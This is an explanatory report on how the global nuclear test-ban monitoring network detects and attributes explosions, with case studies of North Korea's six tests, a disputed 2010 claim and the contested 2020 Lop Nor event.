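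The network is still growing. On 5 October 2026 the CTBTO certified IS54 at Palmer Station, near the tip of the Antarctic Peninsula, the last station the United States had to build for the IMS. According to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*, the team shipped about 8 tons of equipment by sea and built the array in 20 days. Because bringing in fuel is difficult, the station runs on solar power and batteries and uses half the electricity of other IMS sites. IMS stations must operate at least 98 percent of the time, and IS54 has not yet met that requirement over several Antarctic winters.

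### Why radioactive debris is proof

When uranium or plutonium atoms split, most of the fragments are radioactive isotopes of lighter elements, which chemical explosives don't produce. Two typical fragments are barium-140 and cesium-137, and a bomb produces them in well-known proportions.

In an atmospheric test, most of these isotopes attach to dust and drift with the wind. An IMS station pumps air through a filter and measures the gamma rays from the trapped dust. Each isotope emits gamma rays of particular energies, so the measured energies show which isotopes are present.

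A single isotope may be weak evidence of a nuclear test. Cesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years, and IMS stations have recorded increases in it from forest fires, which released cesium that trees had absorbed after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Barium-140 has a half-life of about 13 days, so its presence means that atoms split recently. But it can also come from a reactor accident, such as the one at Fukushima in 2011, whose fallout the IMS followed around the world. An accident releases a different mixture of isotopes from a bomb, and the National Research Council considered the two easy to tell apart.

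Radionuclide detection is so sensitive that debris from an atmospheric test would still be detectable after more than a week, even if it had mixed evenly through the whole atmosphere. The Council judged that in most places IMS stations would very probably detect an atmospheric nuclear explosion of less than 1 tonne.

The CTBTO's calculations use a larger explosion of 1 kt, in line with the approximate size that governments informally aimed to detect when they planned the IMS. They give the probability that at least one station would detect debris from such an explosion in the atmosphere within 14 days. With 79 particle stations, this probability averages about 97 percent worldwide, but it is between 30 and 90 percent over a few areas of ocean near the equator. Detection there depends mainly on whether the wind carries the debris to a station in time, which a larger explosion would not change,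 so the lower probabilities are consistent with a threshold below 1 tonne.

### Xenon and the decay law

Rock traps most of the debris from an underground test. The material most likely to escape is xenon, a noble gas that does not react with anything on its way to the surface. When negotiators drafted the treaty, radioactive xenon monitoring was so new that they required it at only 40 of the 80 radionuclide stations. In 1999 the CTBTO began an international experiment, starting with a single prototype, to find out whether the monitoring would work. By 2012 three companies were making equipment that met or exceeded the requirements.

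That equipment can detect 0.1 to 0.2 millibecquerels of radioactive xenon per cubic metre of air. A becquerel is one decay per second, so at this level a cubic metre of air produces one decay every 1.5 to 3 hours. If all of the xenon is xenon-133, the most useful isotope, each cubic metre contains only about 65 to 130 atoms of it.

Xenon also disappears by itself. The amount left after a time t is

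N = N₀ × 2^(−t/T)

where N₀ is the original amount and T is the half-life. For xenon-133, T is about 5.25 days. Thirty days is 5.7 half-lives, and 2^(−5.7) is about 0.02, so about 2 percent remains. A plume that starts at 5 millibecquerels per cubic metre would fall just below the lower detection limit in that time, even if it did not spread out at all.

The other isotopes disappear at very different rates. (The letter m marks a nucleus that still holds extra energy.)

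| Isotope | Half-life | Left after 7 days | Left after 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xenon-135 | 9.1 hours | 0.0003% | Practically none |
| Xenon-133m | 2.2 days | 11% | 0.008% |
| Xenon-133 | 5.25 days | 40% | 2% |
| Xenon-131m | 11.9 days | 67% | 17% |
| Argon-37 | 35 days | 87% | 55% |

Argon-37 forms when neutrons from the explosion strike calcium in the surrounding soil or rock, so it is not a fission product. The IMS stations do not measure it, but inspectors at a suspected site would look for it.

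### Whether the gas gets out

Gas from an underground explosion can escape quickly through cracks that open immediately, or seep out slowly as air pressure changes. Low pressure during bad weather draws gas up through fractures, and high pressure pushes only part of it back down. After many cycles, some gas reaches the surface.

The National Research Council concluded from past tests that quick leaks could make xenon detectable off-site in at least half of underground tests of about 1 kt or more, even those by experienced testers. It also expected slower seepage and mentioned a theoretical possibility of finding gas more than 300 days after a test. Effectively no xenon-133 would remain after 300 days, which is 57 half-lives. Argon-37 would be a much better candidate because about 0.3 percent of it would be left.

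The CTBTO has also calculated that a network of 39 xenon stations would have, on average, an 88 percent chance of detecting a 1 kt underground explosion within 14 days. The chance would rise to about 97 percent if all 80 radionuclide stations measured xenon. Both figures assume that a tenth of the xenon leaks out promptly. If half of all such tests leaked that much and the other half leaked nothing, the 39 stations would detect 44 percent of the tests. Using all 80 stations would raise this only to about 49 percent, because no station can detect gas that stays underground.

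### The background from medical isotopes

Even when a station detects xenon, the gas may not have come from a nuclear explosion. Hospitals use technetium-99m for scans, and manufacturers usually make its parent isotope, molybdenum-99, by irradiating uranium in a reactor for several days and then dissolving it, which releases xenon. Power reactors also release some.

The IDC's analysts grade each sample from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most consistent with a nuclear explosion. Several times a year a sample gets a 5 because of medical isotope reactors or other ordinary sources, so a 5 alone is not evidence of a test.

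Ratios between isotopes help distinguish gas released by a bomb from gas released by a reactor. A bomb produces all its fission products in an instant. In a reactor that runs for months, the short-lived isotopes decay as fast as the reactor makes them, while the longer-lived ones keep building up for some time. Fresh gas from a bomb therefore contains a higher proportion of short-lived isotopes than gas from a reactor.

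In a simple model, the ratio of xenon-133m to xenon-133, measured by radioactivity, depends only on how long the uranium was splitting. Set the ratio for a reactor that has run for a long time at 1. For a bomb it is the ratio of the half-lives:

5.25 / 2.2 ≈ 2.4

For uranium irradiated for five days to make medical isotopes, the ratio is about 1.6, between the other two.

The ratio then falls because xenon-133m decays faster. The ratio halves about every 3.8 days, dropping from 2.4 at the explosion to 1.6 after two days and to 1 in less than five. An analyst who has only this ratio could therefore confuse two-day-old gas from a bomb with fresh gas from a medical isotope plant. A second ratio, such as xenon-135 to xenon-133, often tells them apart, but xenon-135 has a half-life of nine hours and has usually decayed before the plume reaches a station. The model also leaves out the xenon that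 forms from decaying iodine after the explosion, which shifts the ratios if the gas leaks out early.

If analysts already know that the source was an explosion, they can use the same decay to estimate when it happened. If that time matches a seismic event, the match is much stronger evidence than the xenon alone. To recognize an unusual sample, analysts also need long records of what each station normally measures. The Council recommended more research on this background.

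### Tracing the air back to its source

Radioactive debris does not itself show where it came from, so meteorologists trace it with atmospheric transport modelling. This method uses wind measurements and forecasts to calculate how air has moved. They start with the time and place the sample was collected and work backwards, hour by hour, to find the regions the air had passed over.

The model also estimates how much the air would have been diluted on the way from each possible source:

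C = S × M

where C is the concentration at the station, S is the amount released and M is the dilution factor. Suppose a station measures 1 millibecquerel per cubic metre. If M is 10⁻¹⁵ per cubic metre for one possible site, the release there must have been 10¹² becquerels. For a more distant site with an M of 10⁻¹⁶, it must have been ten times as large. The measurement alone cannot show which is right.

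More samples narrow down where the gas could have come from. If a second station also detects xenon, the source should lie where the two sets of backward paths overlap. A station that detects nothing can rule out places from which the wind would have carried gas to it. The result is still usually a broad region, because the effect of small errors in the wind data grows with each day of travel. Seismic or infrasound data give a much more precise location, so analysts check whether gas released at that place and time could have reached the station. They did this after North Korea's 2013 test, when a Japanese station detected xenon weeks later.

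Analysts can also run wind models forwards to decide where to take samples. The United States has WC-135 aircraft that fly into the predicted path of a plume and collect particles on filter paper and xenon in pressurized spheres. Aircraft can sample much closer to the source than a fixed station can, before the xenon has decayed and spread. The method predates the treaty by half a century. According to the National Academy of Sciences, routine air sampling over the Pacific revealed the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, which the United States had not expected.

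### What a sealed underground test leaves

The Academy rated how much each technology contributes in the places where a state might test.

| Technology | Underground | Underwater | Atmosphere | Near space |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seismic | Major | Major | Secondary | None |
| Hydroacoustic | Secondary | Major | Secondary | None |
| Infrasound | Secondary | Secondary | Major | None |
| Radionuclide | Major | Major | Major | None |
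| Sensors for light and radio pulses | Secondary | Secondary | Major | Major |
| Satellite images | Major | Major | Secondary | Secondary |

The last two belong to national systems, not the IMS. Under water and in the atmosphere, an evader would face at least two strong methods that depend on entirely different physical effects, so a calm day that weakens the infrasound duct, for example, would not remove the fallout.

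The three networks also help analyse seismic events. The IDC uses hydroacoustic data in 20 to 30 percent of its seismic analyses, and hydrophones at Wake Island recorded the P-wave from North Korea's 2017 test, 4,300 km away. Infrasound can help show whether an explosion was near the surface. Radionuclide evidence contributes the most because it can prove that a suspected explosion was nuclear.

Radionuclide stations can detect an underground test only if radioactive gas leaks out. A test with a yield of a few tens of tonnes, deep in rock and far from the sea, sends little energy into the ocean's sound channel and moves the ground above it too little to make infrasound that a distant station could detect. If the rock also holds the gas until the xenon has decayed, the radionuclide stations have nothing to measure. Seismic stations may still record the explosion, but a chemical explosion could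 have produced the same recordings.

A state that also muffled the explosion in a cavity, and still kept the gas from leaking through the cavity walls, could escape detection by all four IMS networks. The remaining physical evidence would be at the site, in the disturbed ground and the radioactive rock beneath it.

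## What the six North Korean tests showed

North Korea is the only country known to have set off a nuclear explosion this century. Between 2006 and 2017 it conducted six underground tests at Punggye-ri, in the mountains of the northeast, and announced each one. The IMS detected all six, according to the CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*.

The magnitudes and station counts below are the CTBTO's. The yield ranges cover several official and scientific estimates, including their margins of error.

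| Test | Magnitude (mb) | Seismic stations | Yield estimates | Radioactive gas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 22 | 0.5–0.9 kt | Xenon-133 in Canada two weeks later |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 61 | A few to 10 kt | None |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 94 | 6–18 kt | Two xenon isotopes in Japan 55 days later, lower levels in Russia |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.85 | 77 | 7–16 kt | Inconclusive readings |
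| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | Over 100 | 12–24 kt | None reported by the CTBTO |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 131 | 60–600 kt | None at IMS stations, but South Korea reportedly detected xenon-133 |

The number of stations rose partly because the explosions became larger and partly because the CTBTO kept adding stations.

### The 2006 test

On 3 October 2006 North Korea announced that it would conduct a nuclear test, and it did so on 9 October. The IMS was about 60 percent complete, with 99 seismic stations operating. Twenty-two of them detected the explosion, including one in South America. The CTBTO's *Verification science* describes how the data centre's software automatically located the explosion from signals at more than ten primary stations. Governments had the result in less than two hours. Analysts put other work aside and issued their reviewed version on 11 October. The Arms Control Association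 gives the area of uncertainty around the location as 880 square kilometres, under the 1,000 that the treaty allows for an on-site inspection.

The P/S ratio at regional stations also showed that the event was an explosion. The National Research Council called the test an excellent real-world trial of seismic methods because it was below a kiloton and in a region where nobody had tested before.

But the low yield also made some people doubt that the explosion was nuclear. The first proof came from outside the IMS. On 16 October the US Director of National Intelligence announced that air samples collected five days earlier contained radioactive debris, which confirmed a nuclear explosion of less than a kiloton.

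The IMS took longer to detect the gas. Only 10 of its planned 40 xenon stations were running, all of them in test mode, and none was near North Korea. A Russian station taking part in the trials was not operating that day. The CTBTO's wind model predicted that the gas would first reach a working station at Yellowknife, in northern Canada, 7,500 km away. The CTBTO's *2006 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* reports that Yellowknife recorded an unusually high concentration of xenon-133 two weeks after the test. (DPRK stands for Democratic People's Republic of Korea, North Korea's official name.) By then about 84 percent of the xenon-133 from the explosion had decayed. Canadian scientists compared the reading with past releases from the Chalk River nuclear laboratories, the main man-made source of the gas at Yellowknife, and concluded that the xenon most likely came from the test.

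The 2006 test showed that an unfinished network could detect, locate and identify a sub-kiloton explosion packed in hard rock. It did not test the network's limits, because its magnitude was 0.7 above the National Research Council's threshold for Asia in 2007, which means about five times the ground motion of an event at that threshold. The xenon reading showed that gas from a small test can still be measurable after crossing an ocean, if it escapes and the wind carries it to a station.

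### Xenon after the later tests

By May 2009 the network had 130 seismic stations, and 61 of them recorded the second test. Analysts narrowed its location to 265 square kilometres. The CTBTO's *Homing in on the event* (2009) predicted that any escaping xenon would reach stations in Japan, Russia or the Philippines within seven to nine days. None of those stations detected any. Although the explosion was several times larger than in 2006 and the network was much better, the evidence that it was nuclear was weaker. American intelligence had said that debris "confirms" the first test, but said only that North Korea "probably" conducted the second.

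The National Research Council suggested that a larger explosion may be easier to contain than a small one. The cavity it creates expands and then shrinks slightly, which squeezes the surrounding rock and closes cracks that would otherwise let gas out. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test* lists other possible explanations, including lessons learned from the first test, a leak too small to detect, and luck. It also mentions that the explosion could have been chemical and staged to look nuclear, though few experts believed this. Staging it would have required packing thousands of tonnes of explosive into a tunnel.

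In *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010*, De Geer (2012) argued that inspectors at the site would have had a good chance of proving that the 2009 test was nuclear, because measurable xenon-133 could have kept seeping out of the ground for up to four months.

In February 2013 governments received the first seismic data on the third test before North Korea announced it. Scientists at Japan's Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) checked readings from stations in and around Japan for three weeks and found nothing significant. But on 8 and 9 April the station at Takasaki, about 1,000 km from the Punggye-ri test site, recorded xenon-133 and xenon-131m together, and a station at Ussuriysk in Russia recorded lower levels. The ratio of the two isotopes indicated that fission had occurred more than 50 days earlier, which was consistent with the test 55 days before.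 The wind model showed that the gas could have come from Punggye-ri. When the CTBTO (2013) announced the detection, it was still trying to rule out a reactor as the source, because the ratio shows when fission happened but doesn't prove a bomb caused it.

After 55 days, less than 0.1 percent of the original xenon-133 remains, and about 4 percent of the xenon-131m. Takasaki could detect the gas only because a lot of it escaped late. Later modelling indicated that gas escaped from the mountain more than once, seven to eight weeks after the test. Activity at the site, such as opening a tunnel, can cause such a release, so a state that kept its tunnels sealed might avoid one.

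The next three tests did not produce a clear result. Two months after the January 2016 test, the CTBTO's *2016 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2016) called several readings "not conclusive" because they could have come from the test or from other sources. The 2017 explosion was far larger than the rest, but the IMS found no radioactivity from it, according to the CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017), even though the cavity probably collapsed eight and a half minutes later, causing a second seismic event. Defense One's *North Korea Is Testing Not Just Bombs* mentions reports that South Korean monitors had detected xenon-133, but other sources of the gas still had to be ruled out.

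The seismic stations detected all six tests, while the radionuclide stations found gas that analysts could link to a test after only two. Only one of the five tests above a kiloton led to a clear detection of xenon. The National Research Council had expected xenon to be detectable off-site after at least half of such tests. If the chance is one half, five tests would produce at most one detection about 19 percent of the time, so the record is disappointing but does not rule out the estimate.

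### Why the yield estimates differ

In an unusual step, the CTBTO published a yield estimate of 100 to 600 kt a few days after the 2017 test. The American public radio station KGOU reported that independent estimates ranged from 120 to 160 kt. Yao's *North Korea Nuclear Tests* gives 109 kt, plus or minus 49 kt.

Part of the difference comes from the magnitude. The CTBTO measured 6.1 and the US Geological Survey about 6.3. The formula for Semipalatinsk gives yields of about 160 and 290 kt for these magnitudes, so a small disagreement about magnitude almost doubles the estimated yield. Individual stations disagree much more. Kværna's 2019 slides, *Near real-time monitoring of the IMS event detection capability*, show that the magnitudes at 74 stations had a standard deviation of 0.35, equivalent to a factor of nearly three in yield. Averaging many stations removes most of this scatter, but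 not errors they all share, such as a wrong assumption about the rock or the depth.

The estimated yield depends heavily on the rock. For the 2013 test, which had a magnitude of 4.9, the formula gives 4 kt in rock like that at Semipalatinsk but almost 14 kt in the more absorbent rock of Nevada. Seismologists consider North Korean rock closer to that at Semipalatinsk, but North Korea has never published a yield that they could use to calibrate the formula.

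The formula also assumes that a small device was buried at a fairly shallow depth, but the tunnels at Punggye-ri run horizontally under a high mountain. Yao puts the 2013 test 490 metres below the surface and the four other tests under Mount Mantap at 690 to 790 metres. The extra depth weakens the waves, so the formula underestimates the yield. Yao estimates 13.5 kt for the 2013 test, more than three times the formula's result. South Korea's defence ministry initially estimated 6 to 7 kt, according to DIAS's *Irish Seismometers Record North Korea Nuclear Test* (2013).

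The depths are uncertain. De Geer cites seismic analyses that put the 2009 test about 550 metres down, but a report that the test tunnel was 2,000 metres long suggests a depth of up to 800 metres. The National Research Council expected the ratio of two tests' yields to be more reliable than either yield alone, because the waves travel through much the same rock. Even so, the 2009 explosion was five times as large as the 2006 one according to the estimates De Geer cites, and 16 times as large according to Yao's.

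These uncertainties matter a great deal for judging North Korea's weapons but less for verifying the treaty, because each explosion would have violated it at any of the estimated yields.

### The claim of a secret test in May 2010

Between 13 and 23 May 2010, four monitoring stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected radioactive xenon or its decay products in air that had passed over North Korea. North Korea had not announced a test, and no seismic network had reported one. The readings puzzled experts, including De Geer of the Swedish Defence Research Agency. After a year's work, he concluded that North Korea had carried out two tests in April and May, with yields of 50 to 200 tonnes (*Isotopes Hint at North Korean Nuclear Weapons Tests in 2010*, Scientific American).

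His argument began with a measurement at a South Korean station at Geojin, near the border. On 13 May the air there contained about four times as much xenon-135 as xenon-133, measured by radioactivity. Xenon-135 decays much faster, so a few days earlier the ratio must have been about a hundred times higher. In an ordinary power reactor the ratio is 0.3 to 0.5.

The station on Okinawa detected barium-140 without the iodine and tellurium that normally accompany it after a reactor accident. Barium-140 forms within minutes from xenon-140, a gas with a half-life of 13.6 seconds. De Geer argued that the gas must have escaped into the air almost immediately and turned into barium there, while the ground trapped everything else. He thought only an underground explosion could do this. Swedish stations had twice found debris with unusually high levels of barium-140, both times from shallow underground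 tests. The ratio of barium-140 to its decay product, lanthanum-140, pointed to 11 May as the date of the event, with an uncertainty of about a day.

The xenon figures from Geojin were a weak point in the evidence, because they came from a South Korean member of parliament and De Geer had to estimate their margins of error himself. A more serious objection was the absence of any seismic signal. De Geer replied that a well-coupled explosion of up to 50 tonnes in North Korea could go undetected abroad.

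In *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in Particular Regions*, Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012) checked this with recordings from Mudanjiang, a station in northeastern China about 370 km from the test site. They used waveform cross-correlation, with the 2006 and 2009 tests as templates, to search five days in April and May 2010. When they first tried the method on the 2009 test, using the 2006 recording as the template, the test stood out clearly, although the correlation was only 0.20. During the five days in 2010 the correlation never exceeded 0.07, and the best matches for the two templates came at different times, as expected from random noise. They concluded that no well-coupled explosion above about a ton had occurred near the test site on those days. Richards told Columbia University's news site State of the Planet (2012) that "you could start a war" with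 a false alarm.

Their search ended on 11 May. In 2015 two other seismologists, Zhang and Wen, reported a small seismic event near the site on 12 May and identified it as a nuclear test. They had used stations in mainland China whose data were not available to most foreign researchers. The discovery seemed to supply the missing evidence, but it did not fit all of De Geer's case. He had cited a North Korean announcement of success with nuclear fusion as support, but 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015) pointed out that the first news of the announcement came out more than seven hours before the seismic event. Satellite images of the site were inconclusive. De Geer defended his conclusion the following month in 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (2015).

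Richards and his colleagues then found the event in recordings from other stations near the border. Kim, Richards and colleagues (2017) placed it 4 to 10 km southwest of the 2009 test and compared its P-waves and S-waves at stations within 400 km. *Nukes or quakes?* in The Christian Science Monitor reports that they judged it to be an earthquake.

This removed the seismic evidence for a test but did not explain the barium and xenon. The seismic limit also applies only to an explosion packed in rock. A hard-rock cavity that muffled the waves by a factor of 20 to 40 would raise the limit from one tonne to 20 to 40 tonnes. A very small muffled test is therefore still possible, but the case for one depends only on the radionuclide readings, and most seismologists who examined the claim did not accept it.

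The dispute over a possible explosion of a few tonnes lasted seven years and depended largely on data from stations outside the IMS. An explosion that size is about a hundredth of the 500 tonnes that the CTBTO gives as the network's worldwide threshold.

### Announced tests and hidden ones

The six announced tests took place in conditions that favoured monitoring. All were at one site, which seismologists knew well after 2006, and five were under the same mountain. The hard rock there transmits seismic waves well. Several IMS stations are within 1,200 km, and China, Japan and South Korea have dense networks of their own. Natural earthquakes of similar size are rare in North Korea, so each test stood out. There is no sign that North Korea tried to muffle any of them.

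Monitors detected all six tests that North Korea announced, but that does not show how many hidden tests they would miss. A state that successfully hid a test would not announce it, so it would not be counted.

The IMS would probably have missed North Korea's 2006 test if the same device had been set off in a hard-rock cavity with a muffling factor of 20 to 40. The magnitude would have fallen from 4.1 to between 2.5 and 2.8. According to figures that Schaff and colleagues cite, the IMS stations could have missed an explosion of up to almost magnitude 3 at the site that day. Adding the Mudanjiang station would have lowered that limit to about 2.55, so a national system with that one extra station might have detected the muffled test. The actual, unmuffled test doesn't show whether monitors would have noticed the digging or a leak.

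### The earthquakes that followed

Since the last test, frequent small earthquakes at Punggye-ri have provided a better trial of how small a signal seismologists can find. The explosions appear to have reactivated old faults there. A team from Pusan National University in South Korea and several Chinese institutions searched recordings from stations in South Korea and China, using earlier earthquakes as templates, much as in cross-correlation. Starr (2026) reports in *North Korea Stopped Nuclear Testing in 2017* that the team found 1,399 earthquakes between 2008 and May 2025 and located 955 of them precisely.

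According to *N. Korea nuclear tests reactivated dormant faults* (Jung, 2026), about 60 of the earthquakes came before the 2017 test and about 1,330 after it. The early ones had magnitudes of about 1.0 to 1.3, and the largest reached 3.4. A fully coupled explosion of magnitude 1 in good rock would have a yield of less than half a tonne, although this conversion is very rough for such small events.

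The IMS can also find many of these signals. Dando, Dichiarante and colleagues, in *Investigating the seismicity around the DPRK test site*, ran 31 templates through the recordings of just two IMS arrays, one in South Korea and one in Russia. They detected 198 events near the test site, 114 of which the data centre's analysts had not listed. Those 114 events had magnitudes between 1.8 and 3.1, equivalent to fully coupled explosions of roughly 2 to 45 tonnes. At its strict setting, the method also missed 25 events that the analysts had found.

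Richards said in 2018, as quoted in Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *North Korea's 2017 Bomb Test Set Off Later Earthquakes, New Analysis Finds*, that North Korea could no longer do anything in secret and expect to get away with it. That is reasonable for an ordinary test at Punggye-ri, but it goes too far for one muffled by a cavity. If the smallest detectable event is equivalent to 2 tonnes packed in rock, a good hard-rock cavity would raise the limit to between 40 and 80 tonnes. Templates also lose their value away from where the earlier events occurred. The 2006 test was only about 2.6 km from the 2009 test, yet it matched the other events so poorly that Dando and colleagues left it out of their groupings.

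The earthquakes also make monitoring harder. Most are less than 1 km below the surface, about as deep as the nuclear tests, so analysts cannot use depth to rule out an explosion as they can for most earthquakes in Korea, which are around 15 km down. Metcalfe, in *North Korea's nuclear tests have turned this mountain into an earthquake hot spot*, quotes the Pusan team's warning that earthquakes years after a test may "blur distinctions between explosion-related and tectonic events". The ratio of P-waves to S-waves still distinguishes the larger earthquakes from explosions. Dando and colleagues compared the five largest earthquakes with all six nuclear tests and found a clear separation at every frequency they measured. They did not publish the same comparison for the hundreds of smaller earthquakes, whose signals are closer in size to those of a hidden test.

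## The disputed 2020 event at Lop Nor and the treaty's provisions for inspection

In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly setting off a nuclear device on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nor, its test site in the western region of Xinjiang. It said China had set off the device in a cavity to muffle the explosion. China denies the accusation. The only evidence the United States has published is a record of a magnitude 2.75 tremor, far smaller than anything the IMS can reliably identify.

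### The accusation and the denial

Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, made the accusation on 6 February at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Michigan Public (2026) quoted him as saying China "conducted one such yield-producing nuclear test on June 22 of 2020". He also said China was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Some later accounts, such as Khomenko's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban?*, apply that figure to past tests, but DiNanno gave no yield for the 2020 test.

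*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory. Earlier American reports had only expressed concern. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* notes that the State Department's compliance report of April 2025, almost five years after the event, did not mention any such test.

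On 17 February DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw gave the event's magnitude and time, 09:18 GMT, and said a station in Kazakhstan, 720 km away, had recorded it. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* quotes him as saying it was "entirely not consistent with an earthquake". He was a little more cautious in Geneva the following week, calling it "a probable explosion", according to Newsday.

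China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that American testing would resume "on an equal basis" with other countries. China's ambassador in Geneva said his country had never violated the treaty.

### One station and two small events

The CTBTO first stated, on 6 February, that the IMS had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test. On 17 February, it reported the two very small events 12 seconds apart. The statements are compatible, although Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, found the change hard to explain. The first statement covered only events that looked like nuclear tests, while the second covered anything detected at 09:18. Once analysts knew the minute, they could also search the data centre's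 unassigned detections.

The IMS would normally miss an event this small. According to the National Research Council's figures, it has a 10 percent chance of detecting a magnitude 3.0 event in Asia, and this event was smaller. NORSAR found the signal at only one station, the one in Kazakhstan, but an event must be detected at three stations to be included in the IDC's bulletin.

That station, at Makanchi, is an array, so its recordings give a direction and a rough distance. At 720 km, an error of 5 degrees in the direction moves the calculated location by

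720 × tan 5° ≈ 63 km

The CTBTO's published coordinates for the two events are about 59 km apart, so the events could easily have come from the same place. Osugi puts both locations well over 100 km from the test site, while Yeaw places the event at the site itself. NORSAR said the location "cannot be tightly constrained".

Stone's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (*Science*, 2026) reports that an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity it created can produce two closely spaced tremors, but so can ordinary earthquakes. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, published in August 2026 by the German foreign-policy institute SWP, is much more confident, concluding that the second signal came from a collapse and that the pair fits neither an earthquake nor a typical mine blast. It also states that national monitoring stations recorded the event, but does not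 name them. A collapse would have to happen where the explosion did, and the published locations are too rough to show whether the two signals came from the same place.

### Explosion, earthquake or mine blast

The best evidence for an explosion is that the P-waves were strong compared with the S-waves. NORSAR confirmed that they were, but warned that an earthquake can look the same when only one station records it. An earthquake sends out stronger S-waves in some directions than in others, and a station in a direction where they are weak will measure a misleadingly high ratio of P-waves to S-waves. Seismologists normally guard against this by averaging measurements from several stations.

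Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology and verification, told the American radio network NPR that he saw no "really strong conclusive evidence" (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). NORSAR has published its conclusion that it can neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

Known explosions at the site are also a poor guide to such a small event. The ten documented tests there between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), a Californian earthquake-safety group. Even the smallest test moved the ground about 140 times as much as the 2020 event. For the magnitude 4.8 earthquake near Lop Nor in 2022, Gibbons and colleagues had recordings from several regions and could calculate its depth, but nobody has published a depth for the 2020 event.

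If it was an explosion, it may have been chemical. Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst whom Stone quotes, said that "a chemical explosion of only a few to several tons" could account for the signal. Yeaw responded to the mining explanation by saying that the signals indicated a single explosion, whereas mines normally fire many charges in sequence. That is a reasonable argument against routine mine blasting, but it does not rule out a single chemical charge. Khomenko, citing *The Washington Post*, quotes Yeaw as saying that the nuclear yield was "pretty obvious from the seismic graphs", but seismic waves alone cannot show that an explosion was nuclear.

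Kitov looked for the event with waveform cross-correlation. He processed IMS data for 21 to 23 June 2020 from an area of roughly 580,000 square kilometres around Lop Nor, using 76 earlier events as templates. The software found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June, while the IDC's bulletin lists only one in the area for those three days. No analyst has reviewed the 30 events.

Twenty of them happened between 06:00 and 15:00, which Kitov took as a sign of mining and other industrial activity. If those times are in GMT, as his other times are, they correspond to about noon to 9 p.m. solar time in Xinjiang. The alleged test falls within that period, on a Monday afternoon. A mine might well blast at that hour, but a test crew might also work then.

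Kitov did not single out the 09:18 event. He processed three days because news reports had given only a date, without a time zone. His method was unlikely to find the event. His templates came from a grid with points 1.5 degrees apart, or about 165 km from north to south, but at regional distances a template works only within several kilometres of its source. A signal at only one station would probably not have met his criteria for an event either. His results mainly show that small tremors are common in the region and that the official bulletin omits most of them.

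The only event in the bulletin had a magnitude of 3.87 and happened 80 minutes after the alleged test. It is almost certainly the earthquake that the US Geological Survey recorded about 200 km from the site, at a depth of 10 km. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, considered it unlikely to be related to activity at the site.

### What yield a magnitude of 2.75 implies

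For rock like that at Lop Nor, the magnitude formula gives

log₁₀(Y) = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 ≈ −2.27

so Y is about 0.0054 kt, or roughly 5 tonnes packed in rock. With the slope of 1 that the National Research Council prefers for small events, the result is 20 tonnes. Muffling multiplies either figure.

| Basis of the estimate | Packed in rock | Cavity in hard rock (factor 20–40) | Cavity in salt (factor 70) |
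| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formula, slope 0.75 | 5 tonnes | 110–220 tonnes | 380 tonnes |
| Formula, slope 1 | 20 tonnes | 400–800 tonnes | 1,400 tonnes |
| NORSAR, cited by Osugi | 3–15 tonnes | 60–600 tonnes | 210–1,050 tonnes |
| US State Department, cited by SWP | 10 tonnes | 200–400 tonnes | 700 tonnes |

The salt column probably does not apply to Lop Nor, because the National Research Council found no thick salt there. Rodgers and Bermudez describe the site as geologically suited to decoupling because it is built into a salt lake, but a salty lake bed is not a thick salt deposit. Liang reports that China's earlier tests at the site were in granite or other rock.

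All these yields are very uncertain. Seismologists calibrated the formula on much larger explosions. The smallest Soviet test with an announced yield in the Semipalatinsk list was 230 tonnes, and its magnitude was about one unit higher than that of the 2020 event. The formula works only for body-wave magnitude, and American officials have not said which magnitude scale they used. A magnitude from one station can easily be wrong by 0.35, which would change the yield by a factor of two or three. The muffling factor for a nuclear explosion in hard rock is also unknown.

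SWP argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. This argument is circular, because the estimated yield reaches 200 tonnes only if the event took place in a cavity, and the main reason to assume a cavity is the belief that China was hiding a nuclear test. Without a cavity, the same signal would correspond to only 5 to 20 tonnes, which a chemical charge could supply.

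### Evidence that others cannot check

Satellite images have not settled the matter. Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared commercial images of the northern tunnel area taken on 26 March and 25 June 2020, the second three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change, but the site is large, and a test in an existing tunnel might leave nothing visible from above.

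Later images do show a great deal of work at Lop Nor. Stone reports that China has dug three tunnels and put up 30-metre rigs for drilling shafts. Renny Babiarz, an imagery analyst, thinks that two of the recent shafts are "most likely" for tests with a nuclear yield. SWP notes that similar construction is visible at the American and Russian sites. At most, the work is evidence that China wants to be able to test, and it offers little evidence about what happened in June 2020.

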